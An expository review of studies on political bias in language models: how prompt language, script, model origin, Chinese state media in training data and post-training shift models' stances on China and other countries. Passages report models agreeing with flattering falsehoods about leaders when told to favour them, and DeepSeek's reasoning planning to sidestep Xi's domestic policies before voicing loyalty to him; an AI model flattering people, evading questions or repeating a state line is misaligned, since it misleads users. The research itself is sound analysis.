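Suppose 20 percent of a model's English texts are favourable, 50 percent neutral and 30 percent critical, while the shares for its Chinese texts are 40, 50 and 10 percent. The averages are 30, 50 and 20 percent. With base-2 logarithms, the sum for English is 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.058, and the sum for Chinese is about 0.066. The neutral texts add nothing because their share is the same in both languages. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.062, or 0.043 with natural logarithms.

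The measure has no direction, so it can't show which country a difference favours. It also treats the labels as unordered, so a move from "only pro" to "mostly pro" counts as much as a move from "only pro" to "only con".

Lim and Röttger measured the language effect by comparing English and Chinese texts while holding model origin fixed, and the origin effect by comparing American and Chinese models in the same language. The average language effect was 0.0663 and the average origin effect was 0.0559. Judged by the example above, each is like moving very roughly a fifth of the texts from one side to the other. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant (p = 0.038) but small, and the effects vary so much between issues that the averages are a poor guide to any one issue.

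| Issue | Origin effect | Language effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Uyghurs in China | 0.467 | 0.172 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.414 | 0.167 |
| US approach to pandemics | 0.099 | 0.030 |
| US influence in Latin America | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| US policy on Taiwan | 0.099 | 0.091 |
| Xi Jinping's approach to governance | 0.088 | 0.224 |
| China's push for tech self-reliance | 0.010 | 0.211 |
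| China's approach to COVID-19 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.104 | 0.348 |

On every issue in the table except Taiwan policy, one effect is significantly larger than the other. That is true of only 19 of the 60 issues overall, with language ahead on 11 and origin on 8. On US-related issues, origin has the larger average effect, 0.058 against 0.044. On China-related issues language does, 0.109 against 0.083. (These per-issue figures run a little higher than the overall averages, apparently because Lim and Röttger pooled the models from each country before calculating the latter.)

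Tibet and the Uyghurs are the only two China-related issues where the origin effect is significantly larger than the language effect, and they account for about a fifth of the total origin effect across all 60 issues. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which highlights sovereignty and human rights as the China-related issues where language has the larger effect. Without Tibet and the Uyghurs, the average origin effect on China-related issues is 0.057, almost the same as on US-related ones. Language has the larger effect on topics such as technology, COVID-19 and foreign aid.

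Translation may also have inflated the largest language effect. In English, "foreign influence campaigns" suggests covert meddling. The Chinese wording translates back as something like "China's outward influence movement", which sounds much less like an accusation. A model could reasonably write a friendlier text in response to the Chinese wording.

Two models per country is also a small sample, and models from the same country differ. Of Llama's English texts on China-related issues, 20.2 percent were "only con", compared with 11.9 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 11.0 percent for DeepSeek. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini is closer to DeepSeek than to Llama, the other American model.

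### Why refusals gave a different result

A model's origin mattered more than language for refusals, partly because the American models that Pan and Xu tested almost never refused, so switching to Chinese could hardly change how often they did. But every text has some stance, so language could still change the stance of an American model's answers.

The choice of topics also matters, because Pan and Xu mostly asked about things the Chinese government censors, whereas most of Lim and Röttger's issues are ordinary news that Chinese media discuss openly. On Tibet and the Uyghurs, where Beijing enforces an official position, a model's stance in Lim and Röttger's study also depended mainly on its country of origin. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. A developer that trains a model to follow an official position probably wants it to do so in every language.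 On other topics, the model may reproduce the tone of its training text in each language, an explanation that Waight and colleagues tested by tracing state media in training data.

Refusals were rare in Lim and Röttger's data, at most 5.3 percent for any model on China-related issues, but they were concentrated among Chinese models prompted in Chinese. Their breakdown implies that DeepSeek and Qwen together refused more than a third of the Chinese requests for texts about Chinese foreign surveillance, and about a quarter of those about cyber-espionage. Across both languages, they refused only 3 percent of requests about the Uyghurs and 1 percent about Tibet, the two issues where they differed most from the American models. Their texts on these two issues took a more favourable or neutral line than the American models' texts.

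Language effects also occur outside Chinese. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models assessed the war in Ukraine differently depending on the language of the question. Answers leaned further towards Russia in the official languages of countries whose public views Russia more favourably and whose governments give Ukraine less aid and less support in United Nations votes. This correlation doesn't show how those views got into the models, but it held in all three and remained when individual topics were removed.

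### Simplified and Traditional characters

Lim and Röttger wrote their Chinese prompts in Simplified characters, so their results may not apply to users in Taiwan or Hong Kong. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. Most of the team work at Taiwan AI Labs, a research organisation in Taipei that runs a platform for tracking online trolls.

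They took 1,200 Chinese-language news stories from that platform and had OpenAI's o3-mini turn each into a general question without names, places or dates. For example, a story about a factory laying off 500 workers would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. They put each question to DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high in all three versions, which gave 7,200 answers. GPT-4o scored each answer for Chinese state propaganda and anti-American sentiment.

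| Answers flagged, out of 1,200 | Simplified | Traditional | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | 82 | 29 | 1 |
| Propaganda, o3-mini-high | 58 | 19 | 2 |
| Anti-American, DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 29 | 5 |
| Anti-American, o3-mini-high | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing from Simplified to Traditional characters cut the number of propaganda answers by about two thirds for both models. The difference between the models was smaller, and in Traditional characters it was only ten answers, which could be chance. Both models gave propaganda answers, but the American model showed no anti-American sentiment in any language. This fits Lim and Röttger's totals, in which switching to Chinese made only the Chinese models more critical on US-related issues.

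GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, such as slogans and the handling of dissent, and an answer counted as propaganda if it scored at least 1 on any of them. That threshold is low, but about one in fifteen of R1's answers in Simplified Chinese met it, which is notable because most of the questions had little to do with politics. On geopolitics, the shares were 23 percent for R1 and 17 percent for o3-mini-high. But both models were at about 8 percent on tourism, so R1 did not produce more propaganda on every harmless subject.

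One human annotator checked a sample of 60 answers per model for propaganda. Huang and colleagues describe each sample as half flagged and half unflagged, but the agreement scores they report are only possible if GPT-4o flagged 15 of the 60. The annotator accepted 12 of those 15 flags for R1 and 13 for o3-mini-high. With so few checks, the difference between 82 and 58 is uncertain, but both are clearly higher than the one or two flagged answers in English.

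The comparison of scripts also has weaknesses. Software translated the Traditional questions into Simplified Chinese and could have changed the vocabulary as well as the characters. R1 also sometimes answered a Traditional question in Simplified characters, which may have raised its Traditional score.

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, avoided the vocabulary problem by changing only the characters and keeping the words and grammar the same. The model still receives different inputs, because Simplified and Traditional characters mostly have different computer codes. When they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, it described their language, farming, music and festivals, and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with Han people. In Traditional characters, it described surveillance, mass detention and genocide.

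The Simplified answer is mostly accurate and isn't praise, but it is soft censorship because it omits the main reason the Uyghurs are in the news. To look for this on a larger scale, the researchers built a classifier that judges whether a text more closely resembles censored or uncensored Chinese writing. It was right 91 percent of the time in their tests. They combined it with measures of refusals, sentiment and word associations. All seven models they tested, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, differed between the scripts on at least one of the four measures, with more opinionated answers in Traditional characters. A difference on one measure is an easy criterion to meet, but it is unlikely that all seven models met it by chance.

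Script does not always have the same effect, though. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models definitions of 110 things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan, and asked them to name each one. Pineapple, for instance, is *boluo* on the mainland and *fengli* in Taiwan. Asked in Traditional characters, the average model repeatedly gave the mainland word for about 37 of the 110, but asked in Simplified characters, it repeatedly gave the Taiwanese word for only 4. Even the two models built for Traditional Chinese erred more often toward the mainland word than toward the Taiwanese one.

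Lyu and colleagues then asked the same models to choose an employee from a list of ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names. Most picked Taiwanese names more often, whether the prompt was in English, Simplified Chinese or Traditional Chinese. The names' popularity didn't explain this, and the sex they suggest explained only part of it. The researchers found better evidence that models favour certain characters, such as the Traditional form of the surname Chen over its Simplified form. At least some script effects probably have more to do with how models process characters than with politics, since a political explanation would have to explain why a model uses mainland vocabulary but prefers Taiwanese employees.

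### Ten questions about Taiwan

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's status. It used only ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?", each asked in English and in Traditional Chinese.

Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the scoring follows Taiwan's position. An answer passes only if it acknowledges the sovereignty and self-governance of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. It fails automatically if it contains certain phrases, including "One China principle". An answer could therefore fail even if it neutrally explained both governments' claims or mentioned the principle only to say that Taiwan rejects it. Ko did the scoring, with a second reviewer for ambiguous cases, and used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, as a research assistant.

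| Model | Origin | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | United States | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 4 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2 | China | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | China | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | China | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | China | 0 | 0 |
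| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0 | 0 |

A model's origin affects its score far more than the language does here. The ten American models averaged 8.1 out of 10 in Chinese and 8.8 in English, while the six Chinese models averaged 2.5 in Chinese and 1.7 in English. The results for Tibet and the Uyghurs, on which Beijing also allows only one position, show the same pattern. But a low score does not necessarily come from Chinese influence, since the French model scored lower than MiniMax.

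Ko draws more attention to the Chinese models' lower scores in English, and suggests that their developers deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners. The evidence for this is very weak. Qwen 2.5 and Kimi each did worse in English by one question, MiniMax did better by one, and two models scored zero in both languages. Only DeepSeek Chat differed by more than one question, passing four in Chinese that it failed in English and none the other way round. Ko reports this difference as significant (p = 0.046), but uses an approximation that is unreliable for so few cases. An exact calculation gives p = 0.125, which is the probability, 2 × (½)⁴, that all four differences would go the same way if each were equally likely to go either way.

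The choice of script may also explain the pattern. Ko tested only Traditional characters, which drew much less propaganda from R1 than Simplified ones did in Huang and colleagues' test. The Chinese scores might well have been lower in Simplified, as Ko also expects. Ko's paper also claims that 15 of the 17 models show language bias, but in its own results only 12 were inconsistent between the two languages.

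### Ratings of world leaders

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a Chinese model prefers China to other countries, which the experiments above did not. The team had DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and France's Mistral rate six world leaders on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). They collected the ratings over three days in March 2025, and the number of answers ranged from 1,200 for DeepSeek to 10,000 for Mistral.

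All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy above neutral overall, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump below it. Only DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping above neutral, but it still rated Macron higher and placed Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Of the countries the researchers asked about, DeepSeek rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Like the other models, it rated Russia and China lowest.

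DeepSeek rated Xi more favourably than the American and French models did, but it did not rate him above every Western leader, so whether it favours its home country depends on the comparison. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Chang and colleagues think DeepSeek picked up the views of the Western media in its training data. They also suggest that friendly coverage of Macron's 2023 visit to China raised his ratings, which is plausible but untested.

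The ratings also changed with language. DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English, and rated Xi highest in Simplified characters. GPT-4o's ratings changed in much the same way, though it rated Xi far lower throughout. Nearly all these differences are statistically significant, but asking one question thousands of times gives a very precise average only for that wording. It does not show how the model would respond to a different wording.

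A score from 1 to 5 also leaves out a good deal. In one case, DeepSeek's written reasoning described a request to rate Xi as "highly sensitive" and included a plan to avoid his domestic policies. Its answer then included the sentence "We resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership", which would matter more to most readers than the score beside it.

In another experiment, the researchers told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to regard each leader, then asked how far they agreed with false claims about him. The more favourable the instruction, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Putin rides bears. The results for hostile falsehoods were less predictable. DeepSeek generally agreed with them more as the instruction became less favourable, but it always rejected the rumour that Xi was under house arrest after a coup. It rejected a false story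 about Macron's wife just as consistently, so it may reject personal attacks in general rather than protect Xi in particular.

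## State media in training data and its effect on American models

American models write more favourably about China in Chinese than in English, even though China's regulator does not oversee them. One possible reason is that their Chinese training data includes text that the Chinese government wrote or arranged. Waight and colleagues tested this explanation in six studies, which *Nature* published together in May 2026.

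### State text in an open training corpus

The researchers use "state-coordinated media" to mean news that the state scripts or curates, and they used two collections of it. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research traced to scripts from the central government. Both party and commercial newspapers printed these articles, so readers could not easily tell where the words came from. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

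They searched for this material in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, which includes about 189 million documents in Chinese. For each document they listed every run of five consecutive words, then measured how far two lists overlapped. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the measure is:

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in A × runs in B)

The threshold for a match was 0.2, which is the score for two documents that have 100 runs each and share 20 of them (20/100). A 100-run article copied whole into a web page with 2,500 runs also scores 0.2, because 100/√(100 × 2,500) = 100/500. A match can therefore be a full reprint on a page with a lot of other text or a few copied sentences in a short text. Two assistants checked a sample by hand. Of the pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86 percent involved copying, and the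 other judged that 95 percent did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese total. The share was higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword, and close to the overall rate among documents about football and the weather.

Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the difference because it leaves out copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for state text, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

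Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten most common sources included a biotechnology company and a site for reading novels. A developer who blocked every official Chinese website would therefore keep most of this text. Many of the matches are probably stock official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet rather than reprints of particular articles.

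### What commercial models had memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs of it in five of the companies' models. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning one ending into the other took fewer single-character edits than 40 percent of the longer ending's length.

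The models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The researchers chose phrases that recur often, so these percentages do not apply to state media as a whole. A stricter limit of 20 percent cut the rates by about half.

Official Chinese is formulaic, so a model might guess an ending it had never seen. To check this, the researchers counted how each ten-word opening continued in about 9.5 million web documents. They summarised the variety with Shannon entropy, where p is the share of cases with a given continuation:

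H = −Σ p log p

The entropy is zero if an opening always continues in the same way. This was true of 44 percent of the ordinary phrases but only 6 percent of the state ones, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess.

The researchers also tested the models on 6,499 three-sentence passages from scripts that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day. The models produced 50 near copies of 37 different passages, and Claude Opus accounted for 26 of the copies. Four of the five models completed Xi's message of condolence to Putin after a passenger plane caught fire at a Moscow airport. Such messages follow a template, so a model might nearly reproduce one after training only on similar messages. Still, the tests together make it very likely that American models trained on Chinese state text, though they don't show whether that text changed the models' answers.

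### Training a model on more of it

To find out, Waight and colleagues changed the training text themselves. They took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pre-training in three separate versions:

- one on scripted news articles
- one on unscripted articles from Chinese newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- one on ordinary Chinese web text, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media

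The researchers trained each version on up to 64,000 examples, then gave all of them the same short post-training on 6,706 mostly English examples. They used GPT-4o to compare the versions' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama model that had received only the post-training.

After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. Versions trained on unscripted news and on web text also became more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the web-text version answered yes. The unscripted-news version answered no and described a hybrid system, while the scripted-news version called China a democracy.

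The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative because both sets of articles are in Chinese, come from state-controlled newspapers and cover similar subjects. Language alone therefore can't explain why the scripted articles had a larger effect. But the result for web text shows that some of the shift comes from Chinese text in general. That text has also passed through Chinese censorship, which removes criticism without adding scripts.

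The effect spread to other languages. It was strongest in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with Simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean and English. The researchers found the same overall pattern with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

One of *Nature*'s anonymous referees objected that developers train commercial models on huge, mixed collections, in which state text is a small part. Waight and colleagues replied that state text is a fairly large part of the Chinese text on leaders and institutions, but agreed that they could not reproduce commercial training. They also trained their models on the state text late in the process, when it probably has more influence. When they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect of the state text became smaller. Commercial developers do far more post-training, which could weaken the effect further or could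 itself introduce much of the bias.

### The same question in two languages

The next two studies tested commercial models. If state media influences the models' Chinese answers more than their English ones, the Chinese answers should describe China's government more favourably.

In the first test, which the researchers registered in advance, GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries in both languages. Nine research assistants saw each pair of answers in a single language, without knowing which had come from the Chinese prompt. They picked the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time on questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, on the other questions.

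On many of the questions about other countries, most of the assistants favoured the same answer, sometimes the Chinese-prompted one and sometimes the English one. These differences cancel out in the second average, so the control shows no overall tilt, but language may still have changed individual answers.

The team then used judge models to compare answers to 828 questions about six countries. The table shows the results for the questions about China.

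| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The larger model from each company showed the larger effect. Chinese prompts also produced the more favourable answer about Russia and North Korea in 53.5 to 77.8 percent of comparisons. There was no clear pattern for English-speaking countries. These results fit the state media explanation, since Chinese state media also defends other authoritarian governments.

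A fifth study used real people's questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party instead of ones written by researchers. It took 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the commercial models again answered more favourably in Chinese. Only about 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics, and nearly half of those asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay. Most users will therefore rarely encounter the effect, but some will share the text they get with other readers.

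Because the researchers changed only the language, these audits are good evidence that the language caused the difference. They can't show why, since censorship, the opinions of ordinary Chinese writers, and post-training that differs between languages could each produce the same result.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes this effect, the effect should also appear in other countries without a free press. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language, so that one government has unusual influence over what people write in that language. They asked four American models 4,941 questions about these countries, roughly 134 per country, in English and in the national language.

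The models' tendency to answer more favourably in a country's national language was generally stronger for countries with lower scores on the World Press Freedom Index. For the countries with the freest press, the models' answers differed little between languages or were slightly more critical in the national language.

The pattern also held with other measures of media freedom. It generally disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so the models are not simply more positive in those languages. It still held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

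Differences were much smaller for questions about political leaders than for questions about countries and institutions, which fits the theory less well. The researchers attribute the smaller differences to Claude's reluctance to judge politicians. But state text in CulturaX was concentrated in documents about leaders as well as institutions, so one might have expected a large effect for leaders.

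This study is purely correlational, and countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in wealth, public opinion and the amount of text they put online. Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the index's two lowest categories, and several of these, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, have languages with relatively little text for a model to learn from.

Text from state media appears in CulturaX, an open corpus, and the memorisation tests suggest that commercial models were also trained on such text. The Llama experiment shows that training on this kind of text can change a model's answers. However, none of the studies trained a commercial model with and without state media. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that state media control best explains all six results. That seems reasonable, but the studies do not show how much of the language effect in GPT or Claude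 comes from state media.

### Nine newer models

The models in the paper are old, so the team repeated the audit with newer ones for the paper's companion website. *Model Audit* (2026) covers GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and 4.3, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro. Each model received 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions in six nations, once in English and once in Chinese. Six judge models then compared each pair of answers.

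All nine models answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese. The effect has therefore lasted through several generations of American models and also appears in DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.59 on the questions about China, meaning that the judges preferred its Chinese-prompted answer 59 percent of the time. This score is not far above the 50 percent baseline, but that does not mean V4 Pro is nearly neutral about China.

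### The gap and the level

The audit measures a gap, the difference between a model's answers in two languages. It doesn't measure a level, which is how favourable the answers are in either language. Suppose a judge scores three models from 0 (very critical of the Chinese government) to 100 (very favourable):

| Model | Level in English | Level in Chinese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 30 |
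| B | 88 | 92 | 4 |
| C | 48 | 52 | 4 |

Models B and C have the same gap, but B strongly favours the government in both languages while C is close to the middle. Model A has by far the largest gap but is less favourable than B in both languages. A model near the top of the scale has little room to become more favourable in Chinese, so a strong lean can keep the gap small.

V4 Pro resembles model B. When asked in English, it described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", the government's own term, and the legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". A separate comparison between models on the same website ranked it the most pro-China model in both languages, with about 40 times the average model's odds of winning a comparison. If an average model wins half its comparisons, V4 Pro would win about 98 percent.

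In the *Nature* paper, Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with GPT-4o's in the same language, and the judge rated R1's as more favourable to China on 99 percent of the prompts about China. The language audits can't show this difference in level between models. Qwen3 Max is an even simpler example, since it failed all ten of Ko's questions about Taiwan in both languages and so had no gap between languages.

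Even if an American model's answers showed no gap between languages, they could be wrong in every language. If OpenAI made GPT translate every Chinese question into English before answering, the gap might vanish while any bias in its English answers remained.

### Judges, translation and refusals

Most of these results depend on judge models, which could be biased. Four of the six judges in the newer audit are also among the nine models tested. A bias towards a judge's own style should not favour one language, however, because both answers in a pair come from the same model. For GPT-3.5, the nine human assistants also reached a similar result to the judge model, though with somewhat different questions. When Waight and colleagues used a sample of human labels to correct the judge's errors in the original audit of Chinese and English, the estimates barely changed. That correction did not cover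 the other languages in the study of 37 countries, where the results for Claude were somewhat weaker when the judge read the answers in the national language instead of English.

Translation could also change the tone of an answer. The researchers show each pair to the judge twice, once with both answers in English and once with both in Chinese, so each answer appears once in the original and once in translation. If translation makes all text sound stiffer, the effect should roughly cancel out, but it might not for political terms that sound favourable in one language and neutral in the other. The newer audit relies on Google Translate, and a mistranslated slogan could affect many answers about Chinese institutions in the same way.

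The two audits treated refusals differently. In the paper, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. The newer audit drops a question if the model refused it in either language, which removed 22.5 percent of the questions for V4 Pro and 23.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This avoids a flaw in the old method: if a model refused in Chinese and answered in English, the English answer counted as more favourable, even if it was harsh. But dropping these questions also hides censorship, because a model that refuses only in Chinese then looks the same as one that answers in both languages. The refusals often concerned leaders of other countries, so the scores for China may have changed less than the rest. The team has published the code, so others can put the refusals back.

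### Is English a neutral baseline?

All the language audits compare one language with another, usually English. The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington* (2026) objects that the paper's criteria for Chinese state propaganda apply equally to American national narratives in English text. If so, a model might sound critical of China in English partly because American institutions shaped the English text. The post argues from the history of slavery and doesn't test any model, so it shows at most that the possibility deserves study.

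Waight and colleagues agree that any institution that produces enough consistent text could influence models, and say they focused on states because state institutions are the most powerful. Using Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language in the study of 37 countries makes it less likely that the link with press freedom comes from something peculiar to English. But neither point shows that English is neutral.

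A side experiment in the same study suggests that official American information influences answers in other languages. Three models were asked, in the main languages of 59 countries, when children should receive particular vaccine doses. Where a country's official timing differed from the American timing, the models gave the American timing 51 to 69 percent of the time. They were more likely to give the local timing when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country. For GPT-4o, the estimated chance rose from about 8 percent for a country with 60 percent of a language's speakers to about 17 percent for one with 98 percent.

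A model may give a parent in another country the American vaccine schedule simply because that schedule appeared most often in its training data. The schedule is not propaganda, but the parent still gets the wrong date. Comparing the answer with the English one would not reveal the error, because both would give the American schedule.

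## Base models and chat models from seven developers

Waight and colleagues' Llama experiment did not show how much of a commercial model's bias comes from post-training. To study this, Bladon and Bent, of Duke University, compared seven chat models with their base models. Any difference within a pair should come from what the developer did after pre-training.

The Chinese models are Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, GLM 4 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. The others are Llama 3 and Gemma 4, from the United States, and Mistral, from France. All have between 7 and 9 billion weights, few enough to run on one graphics card, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

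### One scenario, from prompt to score

The test consists of 79 short descriptions of incidents between two countries, such as border skirmishes, cyberattacks and trade disputes. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B calls the intrusion deliberate. The researchers filled in the names of eight countries, which form 28 possible pairs.

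Suppose the pair is China and Japan. The model answers both questions, about who acted more and who acted *less* justifiably, first with a Chinese aircraft in Japanese airspace and then with the names swapped. With invented probabilities, the four answers might look like this:

| Question | Country A | P(A) | P(B) | Log-odds for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More justified | China | 0.90 | 0.10 | +2.20 |
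| More justified | Japan | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.85 |
| Less justified | China | 0.20 | 0.80 | −1.39 |
| Less justified | Japan | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1.10 |

The "more justified" answers average +1.52, which is China's score against Japan in this scenario. Swapping the names reverses both the roles and the letters, so the average also cancels out any general sympathy for the side that lost its aircraft. The "less justified" answers average −1.24. We would expect this opposite sign if the model prefers China, whereas a model that only associates the word "China" with stories about airspace might pick China both times.

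The researchers kept a scenario only if the signs were opposite in at least 70 percent of the 42 combinations of 14 models and three languages (English, French and Chinese). This coherence filter left 31 of the 79 scenarios. It could exaggerate the results, because it selects the scenarios on which models show a consistent preference. But the base and chat models were tested on the same 31 scenarios, and the effects kept their direction when the researchers lowered the threshold to 50 percent, which kept 75 scenarios. A model's China score is its average over the scenarios and China's seven opponents.

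The measurement had to be corrected for two of the chat models, GLM and Yi. GLM always starts its answer with a line break and Yi often starts with an opening bracket, so at first the researchers found almost no probability on A or B. They then supplied the opening character themselves and measured the probabilities of A and B immediately after it. The corrected results show that post-training moved Yi slightly away from China, whereas the uncorrected ones would have seemed to show a move towards it.

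### Scores before and after post-training

The table gives the China scores in English. The last column comes from a follow-up test in which each chat model wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing.

| Model | Country | Base | Chat | Shift | Chat, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 | +0.84 |
| GLM 4 | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 | −2.47 |
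| Baichuan 2 | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3 | United States | −0.2 to −0.3 | −0.96 | −0.7 to −0.8 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | United States | −0.2 to −0.3 | −1.01 | −0.7 to −0.8 | −4.65 |
| Mistral | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 | −3.27 |

Qwen's base model showed no significant preference, while its chat model favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. From base to chat, three of the four Chinese models moved towards China and all three Western models moved away from it. Bladon and Bent count six of the seven as moving towards the developer's side, with Yi as the exception.

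The Western chat models turned against China without clearly favouring their own countries, so "the developer's side" describes their results only loosely. Mistral's chat model scored France, its home country, at −1.46 in English. The Western chat models were also least hostile to China when its opponent was the United States, the opposite of what one would expect if the American models favoured their own country.

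Of the Chinese models, only Qwen was clearly pro-China. Baichuan and Yi were not significantly different from neutral, and GLM was very slightly below neutral. The average of the four is about +0.57, which doesn't describe any of them well.

Qwen, Baichuan and Yi also differed in how they treated China's opponents. Qwen's score for China was +4.39 against Japan and +4.34 against the United States, but only +0.78 against Indonesia. Baichuan favoured China only against Indonesia and Venezuela. Yi clearly favoured China only against the United States (+1.43), and favoured Canada and France over China. Of the three, Qwen is the one most people will encounter. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen and lists Airbnb and Uber among its users.

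Colville, Yang and colleagues seem to contradict this picture in *Guided Intelligence*. They tested models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official Chinese guidance. But the study is qualitative and was funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, and a few guided answers about religion or China's reputation could be enough for a company to fail. Bladon and Bent left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and a model can be neutral about a border skirmish but still repeat the official line on Tiananmen.

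Qwen's preference extended to invented countries, so it did not depend on facts about real ones. Qwen rated Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest (+0.88) and English-sounding Bretherland lowest (−1.03), while Mistral preferred Bretherland to Zhaodong. Instructing Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the score from +3.09 to +1.37 but did not eliminate the preference.

The bias was much weaker when Qwen explained its answers. Its score fell to +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1, and its written answers favoured China and its opponents about equally often, because Qwen tended to pick B whichever country that was. About three quarters of Mistral's written answers went against China. Bladon and Bent treat this test as a confirmation, since six of the seven scores kept their sign. That is fair for the direction of the bias, but the forced-choice score is a poor guide to the written answers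 a user would read, in which Mistral was more biased than Qwen.

### Does the preference come from post-training?

If each developer were equally likely to move its model either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, which would usually count as significant.

That second result depends on two families with doubtful base models. Mistral's base model put only 0.04 percent of its probability on A and B combined, so its score means very little. GLM's base model already had strong preferences about countries, and Bladon and Bent suspect that its training included some instruction-style data. They exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral but still count GLM's shift among the six. When recalculated, the p-value is about 0.08 without Mistral, 0.07 without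 GLM, and 0.17 without either. The pattern across developers is suggestive at best, and only Qwen provides strong evidence.

The study also supports no conclusions about DeepSeek. The researchers tested a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model but dropped it because the base version gave much the same answer whether they asked who acted more justifiably or who acted less justifiably, and the chat version's answers to the two questions were almost unrelated.

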